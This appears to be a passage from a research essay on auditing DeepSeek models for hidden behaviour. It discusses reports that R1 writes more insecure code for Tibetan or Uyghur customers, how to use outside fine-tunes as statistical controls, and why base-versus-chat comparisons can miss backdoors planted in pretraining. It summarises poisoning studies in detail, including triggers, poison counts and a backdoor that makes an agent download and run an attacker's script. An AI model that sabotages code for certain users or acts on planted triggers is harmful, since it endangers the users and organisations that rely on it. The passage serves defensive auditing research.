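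Its earlier tests complicate the political explanation because they also covered the Islamic State. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) dates the tests to September of that year, and Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State. Western developers also have good reason to train their models to be cautious about that group. Perhaps R1 writes worse code for any customer that its training associates with danger, and Chinese training material places Uyghurs and Tibetans in that category.

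### How strong the evidence is

The figure for Tibet comes from one description, for which the company collected 250 answers. Of these, 27.2 per cent is 68. If the 19 per cent also comes from 250 answers, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.0375$$

The difference is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be moderately convincing for a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120, and one or two would be this high by chance even if the descriptions had no effect. The calculation is rough because answers to the same task resemble each other. CrowdStrike's claim that several sensitive terms had significant effects is stronger evidence than the Tibet example, though the company did not publish rates for all 121 descriptions.

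A study of another model shows how much such figures can vary. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) used a security scanner to check code that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote for users described as having different backgrounds. The scanner flagged 48 issues with a neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 with the various descriptions. The highest count is 48 per cent above the neutral one, but the paper found no systematic pattern. Nearly all of these issues were minor, so they are only loosely comparable with CrowdStrike's severe ones.

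gersonkroiz tried and failed to replicate CrowdStrike's result, in several experiments on R1 described in the LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The main experiment used two of CrowdStrike's sensitive terms and a control, with 20 tasks and five answers to each. The answers showed no noticeable difference, whether they were graded from 1 to 5 or checked with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. There was also no noticeable difference in 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that checks code with a program instead of a language model. R1 also solved general programming problems normally when the prompt contained the terms.

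This doesn't refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per condition, a rise from 19 to 27 per cent would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. The tasks also differed, because CrowdStrike had not published its own. In gersonkroiz's first experiment, 85 per cent of R1's answers counted as vulnerable even without a sensitive term, which left little room for an increase. The larger CyberSecEval test would have detected the effect about two-thirds of the time if the rates matched CrowdStrike's. The effect may be real, but it is probably smaller or more task-dependent than the headline figure implies.

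### What a test on V3-Base would show

Neither CrowdStrike nor gersonkroiz tested the base model, V3-Base, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. It would be fairly simple to run. A base model has no system prompt, so the auditor could describe the customer in a comment at the top of a file, such as "Payment module for a bank based in Tibet", and let the model write the rest. The chat models should receive the same file.

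Because post-training changes coding ability anyway, the auditor should compare how much the sensitive words matter to each model. With v as the share of vulnerable answers, that is

$$D = \left( v_{\text{chat}}^{\text{sensitive}} - v_{\text{chat}}^{\text{neutral}} \right) - \left( v_{\text{base}}^{\text{sensitive}} - v_{\text{base}}^{\text{neutral}} \right)$$

Suppose the chat model's rate rises from 19 to 27 per cent and the base model's from 30 to 38. Then D is zero, and post-training improved the code without affecting the bias. Running the same test on V3, R1-Zero and R1 would narrow down the origin further:

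| Models that write worse code after sensitive words | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| V3-Base and all its descendants, about equally | Pretraining |
| All of them, but R1 much more than V3-Base | Pretraining, strengthened by post-training as with sycophancy |
| V3 and R1, but not V3-Base or R1-Zero | Fine-tuning data or rewards used for both chat models |
| R1 only | R1's own fine-tuning examples or its rewards for helpfulness and safety |
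| R1-Zero and R1, but not V3-Base | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, which may have brought out an existing association |
| None | Chance, the grading or the choice of tasks in the original test |

CrowdStrike's explanation predicts an effect in R1 but not in V3-Base or R1-Zero, since DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on questions with checkable answers. If V3-Base showed the full effect, the explanation would be wrong, and the association would have come from the pretraining text. DeepSeek could still have selected that text on purpose.

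CrowdStrike also tested DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned on R1's answers, and it often showed an even stronger bias than R1. If the effect is real and Llama didn't already have it, fine-tuning on those answers was enough to pass it on. *R1dacted* (2025) found that R1's political refusals also carried over through distillation, though imperfectly. But R1 itself could have acquired the bias at any point in its training before it produced those answers.

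A negative result on V3-Base would need a further check, because a base model might ignore any comment at the top of the file. The auditor could also test a comment that should clearly matter, such as "Quick demo, security not needed". If that comment didn't change the code either, the test couldn't show whether mentioning Tibet affects the base model's code.

Assuming CrowdStrike's rates, the auditor would need about 770 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an 8.2-point difference between the base model and one of its descendants. Testing V3-Base, V3, R1-Zero and R1 with one sensitive and one neutral description each would take only about 6,200 answers, around a fifth of what CrowdStrike collected from R1 alone.

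## How can other people's fine-tunes of the same base serve as a control?

A difference between a base model and its chat model is suspicious only if ordinary post-training doesn't produce it. Nearly every chat model differs from its base by refusing to explain bomb-making, so that difference isn't suspicious. To learn what is ordinary, an auditor can look at control fine-tunes, which are chat models that unconnected parties made from the same base. For example, if DeepSeek's chat model often answered in rhyme, the auditor would have reason to investigate only if five other companies' chat models made from V3-Base didn't do the same.

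### The steps

The auditor should first choose controls that started from exactly the same base checkpoint as the suspect model and went through roughly the same kinds of training. R1's training had many stages, but a control doesn't need to repeat them all. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that DeepSeek went back to V3-Base for the fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. R1's weights therefore went through only one round of supervised fine-tuning and one of reinforcement learning, and the earlier rounds influenced them only through the training data. A control with the same two stages would be a fair match.

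Next, the auditor computes the same measure for every model, such as the relative change of each matrix, its singular values, or the activity of a feature. Measuring feature activity requires a single dictionary shared by all the models. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, doesn't require one. It gives the auditor one count per token for each model, such as how often "Taiwan" was among the 100 tokens whose logits rose most.

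The auditor then ranks the developer's model among the controls and examines whatever only that model shows, by sampling answers and changing the prompts.

The auditor has to run the same search on every model. If the auditor picks the strangest direction in the suspect's weight difference and then looks for it in the controls, the suspect will nearly always show it most strongly, because the auditor chose the direction to fit the suspect. A fair procedure treats each control as the suspect in turn and compares the strangest finding from each model.

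Harmless models also have oddities. Kocher and colleagues recall an auditing game with three harmless decoys and two models that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditing team classified only one of the five correctly. Knowing who made each model helps an auditor with controls, but the auditor still has to judge whether an oddity matters.

### How many controls an auditor needs

Suppose the developer's post-training was ordinary. Its model is then just one more member of the group, and each of the k + 1 models (k controls and the suspect) is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the suspect comes first is 1/(k + 1). In general, the p-value is

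$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect}}{k + 1}$$

| Controls | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

With four controls, even a very strange suspect model can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05. With 19 it can, but only if it scores higher than all of them. If one unusual control scores higher, the p-value rises to 2/20, or 0.1. With 39 controls, the suspect model could come second and still reach 0.05.

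If an auditor compares 1,000 features using four controls, an ordinary model would come first on about 200 of them by chance. Correcting for 1,000 separate tests would take 19,999 controls. A better method is to put all the features on a common scale, take each model's highest score on any feature, and rank the models by that score. This is a single test, so 19 controls are enough again. With fewer, the ranking can still help shorten the list of features to examine.

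Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. Say four controls refuse 1, 2, 2 and 3 per cent of questions about some territory, and the developer's model refuses 40 per cent. The rank-based p-value is 0.2, exactly as it would be if the developer's model refused 3.1 per cent. An auditor willing to assume that such rates follow a normal distribution can use the size as well:

$$t = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1 + 1/k}}$$

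Here x is the suspect's rate, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the controls. With four controls, t has to exceed 2.35 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05. Any refusal rate above about 4.2 per cent would exceed that, and 40 per cent gives a t of about 42. With only two controls, the suspect would have to be 7.7 standard deviations above their mean to reach the same p-value. The test assumes that the rates are normally distributed, but four numbers are too few to check this, and rates of rare behaviours often aren't.

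### Which models started from V3-Base

DeepSeek is the developer under suspicion, so its own V3, R1 and R1-Zero can't serve as controls. The best outside candidate is Cogito, from the American company Deep Cogito. Deep Cogito says in *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) that it built both v2 and v2.1 on "the open-licensed Deepseek base model from November 2024" and did the post-training in-house.

The date is puzzling because DeepSeek released V3-Base in December. The Decoder's *The best open-weight LLM from a US company is a finetuned Deepseek* therefore suggests that the company meant R1-Lite. The European Open Source AI Index, in *Cogito* (2026), names V3-Base. The index entry mistakenly describes Deep Cogito as Snowflake, a different company, but V3-Base is still much more likely. Cogito has 671 billion parameters, the same as V3-Base, and R1-Lite was a reasoning model, not a base model.

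An auditor could settle the question with the weights. The lineage tests described earlier can't tell whether Cogito started from V3-Base, V3 or R1, since all three are related. Distances can. If two parties train the same base separately, their changes are usually close to perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem roughly applies:

$$\lVert W_{\text{Cogito}} - W_{\text{V3}} \rVert^2 \approx \lVert W_{\text{Cogito}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{V3}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert^2$$

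If Cogito moved 3 units from V3-Base and V3 moved 4 in a roughly perpendicular direction, the two chat models are about 5 apart, and V3-Base is the checkpoint closest to Cogito. If Deep Cogito had started from V3 instead, V3 would be the closest. The test fails only if the two changes point in nearly the same direction.

Perplexity's *R1 1776* and Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* look like two more controls. Both come from American companies and have 671 billion parameters. But both companies started from R1, so for R1 1776

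$$W_{1776} - W_{\text{base}} = (W_{\text{R1}} - W_{\text{base}}) + (W_{1776} - W_{\text{R1}})$$

The first term on the right is the post-training the auditor wants to check. An auditor who used these models as controls for R1 would find many of R1's peculiarities in all three and might wrongly conclude that they were ordinary.

Later DeepSeek releases need their own controls. DeepSeek post-trained V3.1 from V3.1-Base, so a fine-tune of that checkpoint can serve as a control for V3.1 but not for V3. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute describes a version of V4 specialised in operations research (planning, scheduling and similar optimisation problems). The institute measures its gains against "the original DeepSeek-V4-Flash", which suggests that it started from the chat model. It also used the model's own answers to help build its 10,000 fine-tuning examples. Even if it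 had started from the base, we could learn little about ordinary chat training from such a specialised fine-tune.

That leaves Cogito as the only clear control for V3-Base, though others may exist. Its two versions come from one company and presumably share much of their training recipe, so they count as one control. With one control, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5.

### What Perplexity and Microsoft changed in R1

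Perplexity, an AI search company, wanted R1 to answer questions that it had been avoiding. According to Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*, the company built a classifier to find user prompts about roughly 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 such prompts in several languages, and trained R1 on new answers to them. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* adds that Perplexity hasn't disclosed exactly where those answers and their reasoning came from.

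Microsoft used more data. It took 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning collection, and added about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects where R1 had shown bias. R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets. Microsoft then compared the three models, using 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocks and several standard benchmarks:

| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
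|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked topics, share uncensored | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Blocked topics, how well the answer fits the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Code completion | 26.0% | 20.0% | 54.0% |

Removing the refusals evidently took little training. But the scores for blocked topics don't show that the answers are true. Microsoft's satisfaction score measures whether an answer addresses the question, and a fluent summary of Beijing's position could do that.

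The table also shows side effects. Perplexity reports that its training had no effect on R1's core reasoning, whereas Microsoft found that the score on a Chinese mathematics benchmark fell by 8.4 points, or 21 of 250 problems. Microsoft was promoting a competing model, so an independent test would be useful. Still, training meant to change one behaviour can easily change others, and an auditor will find such unintended changes in the controls as well as in the model being audited.

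Neither model can serve as a control for R1's post-training, but both are useful for experiments on R1. For example, an auditor could repeat CrowdStrike's coding test on all three models. If only R1 wrote worse code for Tibetan customers, the flaw would probably be connected with the political training that Perplexity and Microsoft partly undid. If all three did, the insecure code and the refusals would seem to be unrelated.

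### Qwen fine-tunes and the pro-government answers

Many more groups can afford to fine-tune Qwen's published bases than V3-Base, because Qwen's are much smaller. But outsiders can't make controls for Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, because Alibaba hasn't released their base models.

Many Qwen fine-tunes have the same flaw as R1 1776, in that they start from a chat model rather than the base. Hugging Face lists NovaSky's reasoning model, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, as a fine-tune of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's chat model. The site's family trees can also be unreliable. It lists DenGreenGren's GrandMobile, whose page is empty, as a descendant of Sky-T1, but gives DeepSeek-V3-Base as its "newer version". *cogito v1 preview qwen 14B* presents Deep Cogito's 14-billion-parameter Qwen fine-tune alongside Alibaba's chat models and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Before using any of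 these models as a control, an auditor should check its starting point with the distance test.

Helpful-only models are trained to help with any request, including harmful ones. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Dumas responded to the observation that helpful-only models based on Qwen often give answers that favour the Chinese Communist Party. He had noticed the same in AuditBench's Qwen models, which often answered questions about the party in its favour instead of refusing. As far as he knew, their training had included no harmful requests and no questions about the party.

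Dumas considered two explanations. He recalled that the AuditBench models had learned from a helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, so they might have picked up its general willingness to answer. Or perhaps any fine-tuning weakens Qwen's refusals, so that it states the official views instead. Under either explanation, Qwen already had the official views and its refusals had been hiding them. His evidence is anecdotal, with no counts or list of questions. The fine-tunes also started from a model that already refused, so they can't show whether the views came from Alibaba's pretraining or its post-training. Training a helpful-only model from the Qwen base, on data that doesn't mention China, would help show which.

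If these observations hold up, a control with weaker refusals may output official views more often than Alibaba's own chat model, because Alibaba's model more often refuses to answer. The auditor should therefore record refusals and official views separately.

### When the controls have learned from the suspect

Even a control built from the right base can inherit a trait through its training data. Other developers like to train on R1's answers because they are free to download and strong in mathematics. If a control picks up R1's habits from those answers, R1 will look ordinary by comparison. MAI-DS-R1 is an extreme case, since it was built on R1's weights and also trained on R1's answers. V3-Base came out less than a month before R1, so nearly everyone who fine-tuned it could have used R1's answers. The European Open Source AI Index found no information about Cogito's post-training data.

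Reading the training data may not be enough to rule this out. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They made one model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect generally appeared only when the two models had the same starting point.

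The reason becomes clear from a simplified calculation. Let Δ be the change that post-training made to the suspect's weights. For some text x, on any subject, the suspect's outputs then differ from the base's by approximately J(x)Δ, where the matrix J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If another party trains the same base to imitate the suspect on this text, the first training step changes the weights by

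$$\delta = \eta \, J(x)^T J(x) \, \Delta$$

with step size η. Multiplying this by the suspect's own change gives

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta \, \lVert J(x) \Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The step can't point away from the suspect's change, whatever the text is about. This holds only for small steps from a shared starting point, and moving in the suspect's general direction doesn't guarantee that the control inherits any particular trait. It is still a problem for this audit, because a control has to come from the same base, and that is the condition that makes subliminal learning easiest.

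Dumas considers the original experiment with numbers unrealistically hard, and says that richer training data can also carry traits between different models. Two unconnected companies that both train on Claude's answers may therefore produce similar models. These would count as two controls in the formula for p but give less information than two independent controls. DeepSeek's model might then stand out only because it sounds less like Claude.

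### Differences in recipe

Differences in training recipes can make an innocent trait look suspicious, which is the opposite of the error that inheritance can cause by hiding a suspicious one. Deep Cogito trained its models to reason briefly, and *Cogito v2 Preview* reports that v2's reasoning chains are 60 per cent shorter than those of an updated R1. It also reports that v2 had not yet received as much computing power as post-training usually needs. On many measures, R1 will therefore differ more from V3-Base than Cogito v2 does, even if neither model has hidden behaviour.

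An auditor can correct for part of this by dividing a model's change on one subject by its average change on all subjects. Suppose R1's activations move by 15 units on political questions and 10 on average, and Cogito's move by 6 and 4. R1's political change is two and a half times Cogito's, but the ratio is 1.5 for both models, so politics doesn't stand out more in R1 than in Cogito.

The developers' countries matter too, because Chinese developers have to satisfy rules on political content that don't apply to Deep Cogito. In a comparison with American controls, R1's refusals about Tibet will stand out, but that censorship is already well known. Controls from other Chinese developers could show which behaviours are peculiar to DeepSeek. But if the state had asked several of them for the same hidden behaviour, those controls would make it look normal, so an auditor needs both American and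 Chinese controls.

### The cost of making controls

Few groups can work with models as large as V3. According to Deep Cogito's *cogito 671b v2.1 GGUF*, the full-precision weights take up about 1.3 terabytes, and running them requires at least 8 Nvidia B200s or 16 H200s. NVIDIA reports in *DeepSeek V3* that it tested its fine-tuning recipe for this family on 256 H100s. Together AI's vendor page *Models / Deep Cogito* puts the cost of training the whole Cogito family, from 3 to 671 billion parameters, at under $3.5 million.

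A well-funded auditor could make the missing controls. V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU hours, so 19 similar runs would take

$$19 \times 5{,}000 = 95{,}000 \text{ GPU hours}$$

At $2 an hour that would cost $190,000, and it would take about 15 days on 256 chips. The real cost would be higher, because the auditor would also have to pay for staff, failed runs and training data that doesn't come from DeepSeek. A recipe like V4's, with more than ten specialist models for every control, would cost far more. But a government institute or a large AI company could afford 19 controls for V3.

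If one team makes all 19 controls with the same software and similar data, they will resemble each other more than models from 19 companies would. Any outsider's model could then rank first, so the p-value of 0.05 would be weak evidence of hidden behaviour. The team should vary the data and methods across the controls. It could also run an independent model such as Cogito through the same test. If Cogito stood out as much as DeepSeek's model did, the controls would be too alike.

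### A trigger that works in every fine-tune

The same collection of models can also help trace a behaviour to the base. If unconnected parties fine-tune V3-Base and a certain phrase makes all their models write insecure code, the trigger more likely came from V3-Base than from each party planting it separately.

An auditor should also type the phrase into V3-Base directly, but some behaviours only become visible in a chat model. For example, a base model that can't yet work reliably as a coding agent may not show how it would sabotage a project until it has been fine-tuned for agent work.

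R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 become useful here because they descend from R1. For a trigger that the auditor first notices in R1, the possible results are:

| Other models in which the trigger works | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| None | R1's post-training, with later training removing the behaviour from its descendants |
| R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1, but not Cogito | R1's post-training |
| R1 1776, MAI-DS-R1 and Cogito | V3-Base, or R1's answers in Cogito's training data |
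| All of these and fine-tunes of Meta's Llama | Something common to many models, such as widely copied web text |

The last row is a reason to include models from other bases. Without them, the auditor might attribute a reaction to V3-Base when almost any language model would react the same way.

A trigger that fails in some fine-tunes may still come from the base, since further training can weaken or overwrite a behaviour. If each fine-tune had a 70 per cent chance of preserving it, independently of the others, all four of a set of controls would preserve it only

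$$0.7^4 \approx 24 \text{ per cent}$$

of the time. All four would lose it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. An auditor who finds that a trigger works in two or three out of four independent controls should therefore still suspect the base.

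## Why can the comparison miss conditioning planted during pretraining?

If V3-Base already contained a backdoor, V3 and R1 could both have inherited it. An auditor who subtracted V3-Base from either model would remove the backdoor along with everything else the two models share. Whether a comparison finds a hidden behaviour depends on when it was planted and which of the compared models shows it.

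### Four cases

Suppose the auditor already knows the trigger and the behaviour, which is the most favourable situation. For each model, the auditor can measure the effect of the trigger:

$$E = \text{rate of the behaviour with the trigger} - \text{rate without it}$$

The comparison gives the difference between the chat model's E and the base model's. In the table, which uses invented figures, an active behaviour follows the trigger 90 per cent of the time and never appears without it.

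| Case | Training stage of the planting | E in base | E in chat | Difference | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Pretraining | 90 | 90 | 0 | Nothing changed, so the behaviour is missed |
| Delayed | Pretraining | 0 | 90 | +90 | Post-training added it (wrong) |
| Erased | Pretraining | 90 | 0 | −90 | Only the base model has it |
| Added | Post-training | 0 | 90 | +90 | Post-training added it (right) |

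Anyone who types the trigger into either model can easily see a behaviour that both models share. But auditors compare models mainly because they don't know the trigger, and a comparison gives them no reason to look at behaviour that hasn't changed.

The delayed and added rows contain the same numbers, so an auditor can't distinguish the two cases by measuring E in these two models. Confusing them could be serious, because an auditor who blames post-training is blaming the developer's own staff, whereas much of the pretraining data comes from web pages that strangers wrote.

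Most of the methods described so far look for behaviours the chat model gained, so they can miss one that post-training erased. Diff Mining, for example, counts the tokens whose logits rose. An auditor who wants to find erased behaviours should also count the tokens whose logits fell, and put the base model first when calculating the KL divergence. Users of the chat model may not care about a behaviour it no longer has, but companies such as Deep Cogito, which do their own post-training on DeepSeek's base, have more reason to care because their training might not remove it.

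A behaviour can come partly from pretraining and partly from post-training. In Llama, for instance, post-training roughly doubled the effect of the attention heads behind sycophancy, so a comparison would find the increase but miss the part already present in the base model.

### Why post-training can leave a planted rule alone

A simplified calculation shows how a rule can both survive post-training and disappear from the weight difference. Each training step, as in the earlier account of rank-one changes, adds a correction g multiplied by the layer's input x. Over the whole of post-training, these steps add up to

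$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i g_i x_i^T$$

Let t be the direction that represents the trigger in this layer. The effect of post-training on the layer's response to the trigger is

$$\Delta W \, t = -\eta \sum_i g_i \,(x_i \cdot t)$$

If the post-training data contains neither the trigger nor anything that the layer represents similarly, every product $x_i \cdot t$ is zero. Then

$$W_{\text{chat}}\, t = W_{\text{base}}\, t + \Delta W \, t = W_{\text{base}}\, t$$

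The chat model's layer responds to the trigger exactly as the base model's did, and ΔW contains no information about the trigger. In a real model, the directions overlap and the earlier layers change too, so the products are small but not zero. Post-training may then weaken or strengthen the rule somewhat.

The same reasoning applies to a delayed behaviour. Say a base model has learned from its pretraining text that answers about teapots rhyme. Given a chat message about a teapot, it writes a second question instead of an answer, so no rhyme appears. Post-training then teaches it to answer, and the rhymes begin. The two models' outputs on teapot messages differ greatly, but ΔW contains only the general habit of answering.

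This suggests a check for an auditor who knows the trigger. If the outputs changed a lot on triggered messages but no direction in ΔW responds to the trigger, the rule was probably already in the base model. This prediction comes from a simplified model of training and still needs testing on models with a known history.

### Behaviour that both models show

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) provided the first direct evidence that behaviour planted during pretraining can last into a chat model. The researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, or written to plant a behaviour. They then trained the models further on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

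Each poisoned model had one of four planted behaviours. In three, a trigger phrase made the model write gibberish, repeat its prompt (leaking any confidential instructions in it), or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and was a preference for certain products or a belief in certain false facts. All except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived post-training.

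The gibberish survived post-training best. Some of the models still wrote it in response to nearly every triggered prompt, but without the trigger their text was no more garbled than that of unpoisoned models. The behaviour also survived when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens were poisoned.

The planted beliefs are closer to what an auditor of political behaviour would look for, because the subject of the question triggers them, without a secret phrase. Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, such as whether California is larger than Texas. They tested the models on questions that had not appeared in training and compared the probabilities of two opposing answers. The poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers. A slanted claim about a disputed territory could presumably enter a base model the same way, and if the chat model kept it, subtracting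 the base would hide it.

For most of these behaviours, the study gives measured rates only for the chat models. For gibberish, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured base models directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. They compared the perplexity of the models' writing, a measure of how improbable each token is on average, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

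With 250 documents, models of every size had an increase of more than 200. With 100, the planting failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of them. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the text. In V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, 250 documents of the same length would make up about 3 tokens in every 100 million, although the experiments don't show that so few would be enough at that scale.

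Together, the two studies suggest that the shared case is realistic, since a base model can write gibberish in response to a trigger before any post-training, and a chat model can keep doing so afterwards. However, the studies measured different models, and gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because it can be measured in a base model. Many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning, which is a reason to expect delayed cases.

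### Behaviour that later training removes

Of the planted behaviours in these studies, compliance with harmful requests came closest to being erased. After safety training, the poisoned models of Zhang and colleagues were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers when the trigger appeared. The trigger still often made the models' text incoherent, so an auditor who compared activations might notice the trigger even though the planted behaviour was gone.

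Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, so it could well have overwritten a habit of complying. But the models had read only about 5 per cent of the text used for a full training run of this kind, and they may have been too weak to learn the behaviour in the first place. Measuring how often the base models showed the behaviour would have settled the question.

Souly and colleagues observed more directly how a backdoor fades. They took a half-trained version of Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once it did so almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. One backdoor faded sooner than another but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so early fading is a poor guide to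 how much of a backdoor will remain at the end.

An appendix to the paper reports that training on alignment data nearly removed the backdoor, but the main text cautions that the study did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

### Behaviour that appears only after post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of a delayed behaviour. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 100 billion tokens of web text. Again, 0.1 per cent of the tokens were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by writing commands. This post-training used only clean data: about 150,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 9,369 pairs of answers for DPO, and 200 tasks for reinforcement learning.

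The planted behaviour was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can change the script at any time without touching the model again. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path that includes the word "anthropic", as might occur on that company's own computers. The user's own request supplies the path, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything at the time of use. This kind of trigger also lets an attacker target a particular organisation, as a state might want to do with a company or ministry.

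For each trigger, the researchers gave every model about 1,000 prompts and made 32 attempts at each. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the command. The table shows the average over three training runs for the more effective of two poisoning methods:

| Model size | Trigger | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
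|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | File path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B | File path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B | File path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B | Rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Nearly all of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data contained no poison. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not learned the chat format in which they tested it. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which allowed the rule from pretraining to take effect.

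An auditor who compared the 4-billion-parameter base with the finished agent on these prompts would therefore find a large difference and attribute it to post-training. With intermediate checkpoints, the auditor would wrongly narrow the cause to fine-tuning, because the behaviour jumps between the base model and the fine-tuned one. They would then search the fine-tuning examples and find nothing wrong with them.

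Hu and colleagues did not test any diffing method on their models, so the claim that diffing would misdate this backdoor is an inference from the success rates at each stage.

The backdoor almost certainly came from the poisoned text, because models trained without that text never produced the command on any prompt, with or without a trigger. After post-training, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models were also about as capable as the clean ones. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned base models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one.

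### How inactive the base models really were

The three runs behind the 30.2 per cent average differed widely. One of the 4-billion-parameter base models produced the command on 1.3 per cent of prompts, one on about 4 per cent and one on 85 per cent, while the finished agents ranged from 87.9 to 96.7 per cent. The behaviour was therefore clearly delayed in two runs. In the third, the base was almost as active as the agent, which is close to the shared case. The runs used the same recipe and differed only in random seed, so which row of the table a backdoor belongs in can depend on chance.

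The difference an auditor sees between the base model and the agent also depends on the number of attempts per prompt. In single attempts, the most active base model produced the command 11.2 per cent of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is $1 - (1 - 0.112)^{32}$, or about 98 per cent. The measured figure was 85 per cent because the rate varied between prompts. The finished agents produced the command in between 37.2 and 61.8 per cent of single attempts, so even in this run the rate had at least tripled. An auditor who made 32 attempts per prompt would see hardly any of that difference, because the base model would also produce the command at least once on most prompts.

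Sampling the base model many times can also show that a delayed behaviour was planted during pretraining rather than added later. Over repeated attempts at each prompt, even the least active base model produced the command on about 13 of the 995 prompts, while a clean model never did. That is roughly one success in 2,400 attempts, so an auditor who knows the trigger would need about 7,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the command at least once.

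The auditor could also place the same request in an ordinary document or after a few sample exchanges, since the base model is more familiar with such text than with the chat format. If the unfamiliar format was suppressing the behaviour, it should then appear more often. The auditor could instead fine-tune the base model on clean data, as outsiders did to make the control models. In the Hu experiments, clean post-training exposed a rule that had been mostly hidden in the base models.

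### How far the results extend to larger models

In the experiments with file paths, the final success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 92.7 per cent in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this. V3's supervised fine-tuning set was about ten times as large as theirs, and nobody knows whether that much clean training would weaken such a backdoor. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of mid-training is also unknown.

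Planting a harmful command seems to take more poisoned text than planting gibberish. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the tokens, the rare string still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter agent. With 250 documents, which was enough for gibberish, the file-path trigger never worked in an agent of this size. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

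The command was also a fixed string. The study leaves open whether pretraining could plant a more flexible behaviour just as durably, such as writing security flaws adapted to each program. That is closer to what CrowdStrike suspected in R1.

### An earlier checkpoint as the reference

To find conditioning that the base and chat models share, an auditor needs a reference without it. One candidate is a checkpoint from earlier in pretraining:

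$$W_{\text{base}} - W_{\text{earlier}}$$

This works only if the checkpoint was saved before the planting began, and there may be no such checkpoint. In the pretraining experiments described above, poisoned documents were scattered throughout the training text. Suppose someone spread 5,000 of them evenly over V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, and the first 250 were enough to plant the behaviour. It would be active after a twentieth of the run, or 740 billion tokens. A developer that saved a checkpoint every trillion tokens, as Xiaohongshu did, would have no clean checkpoint except the random starting weights.

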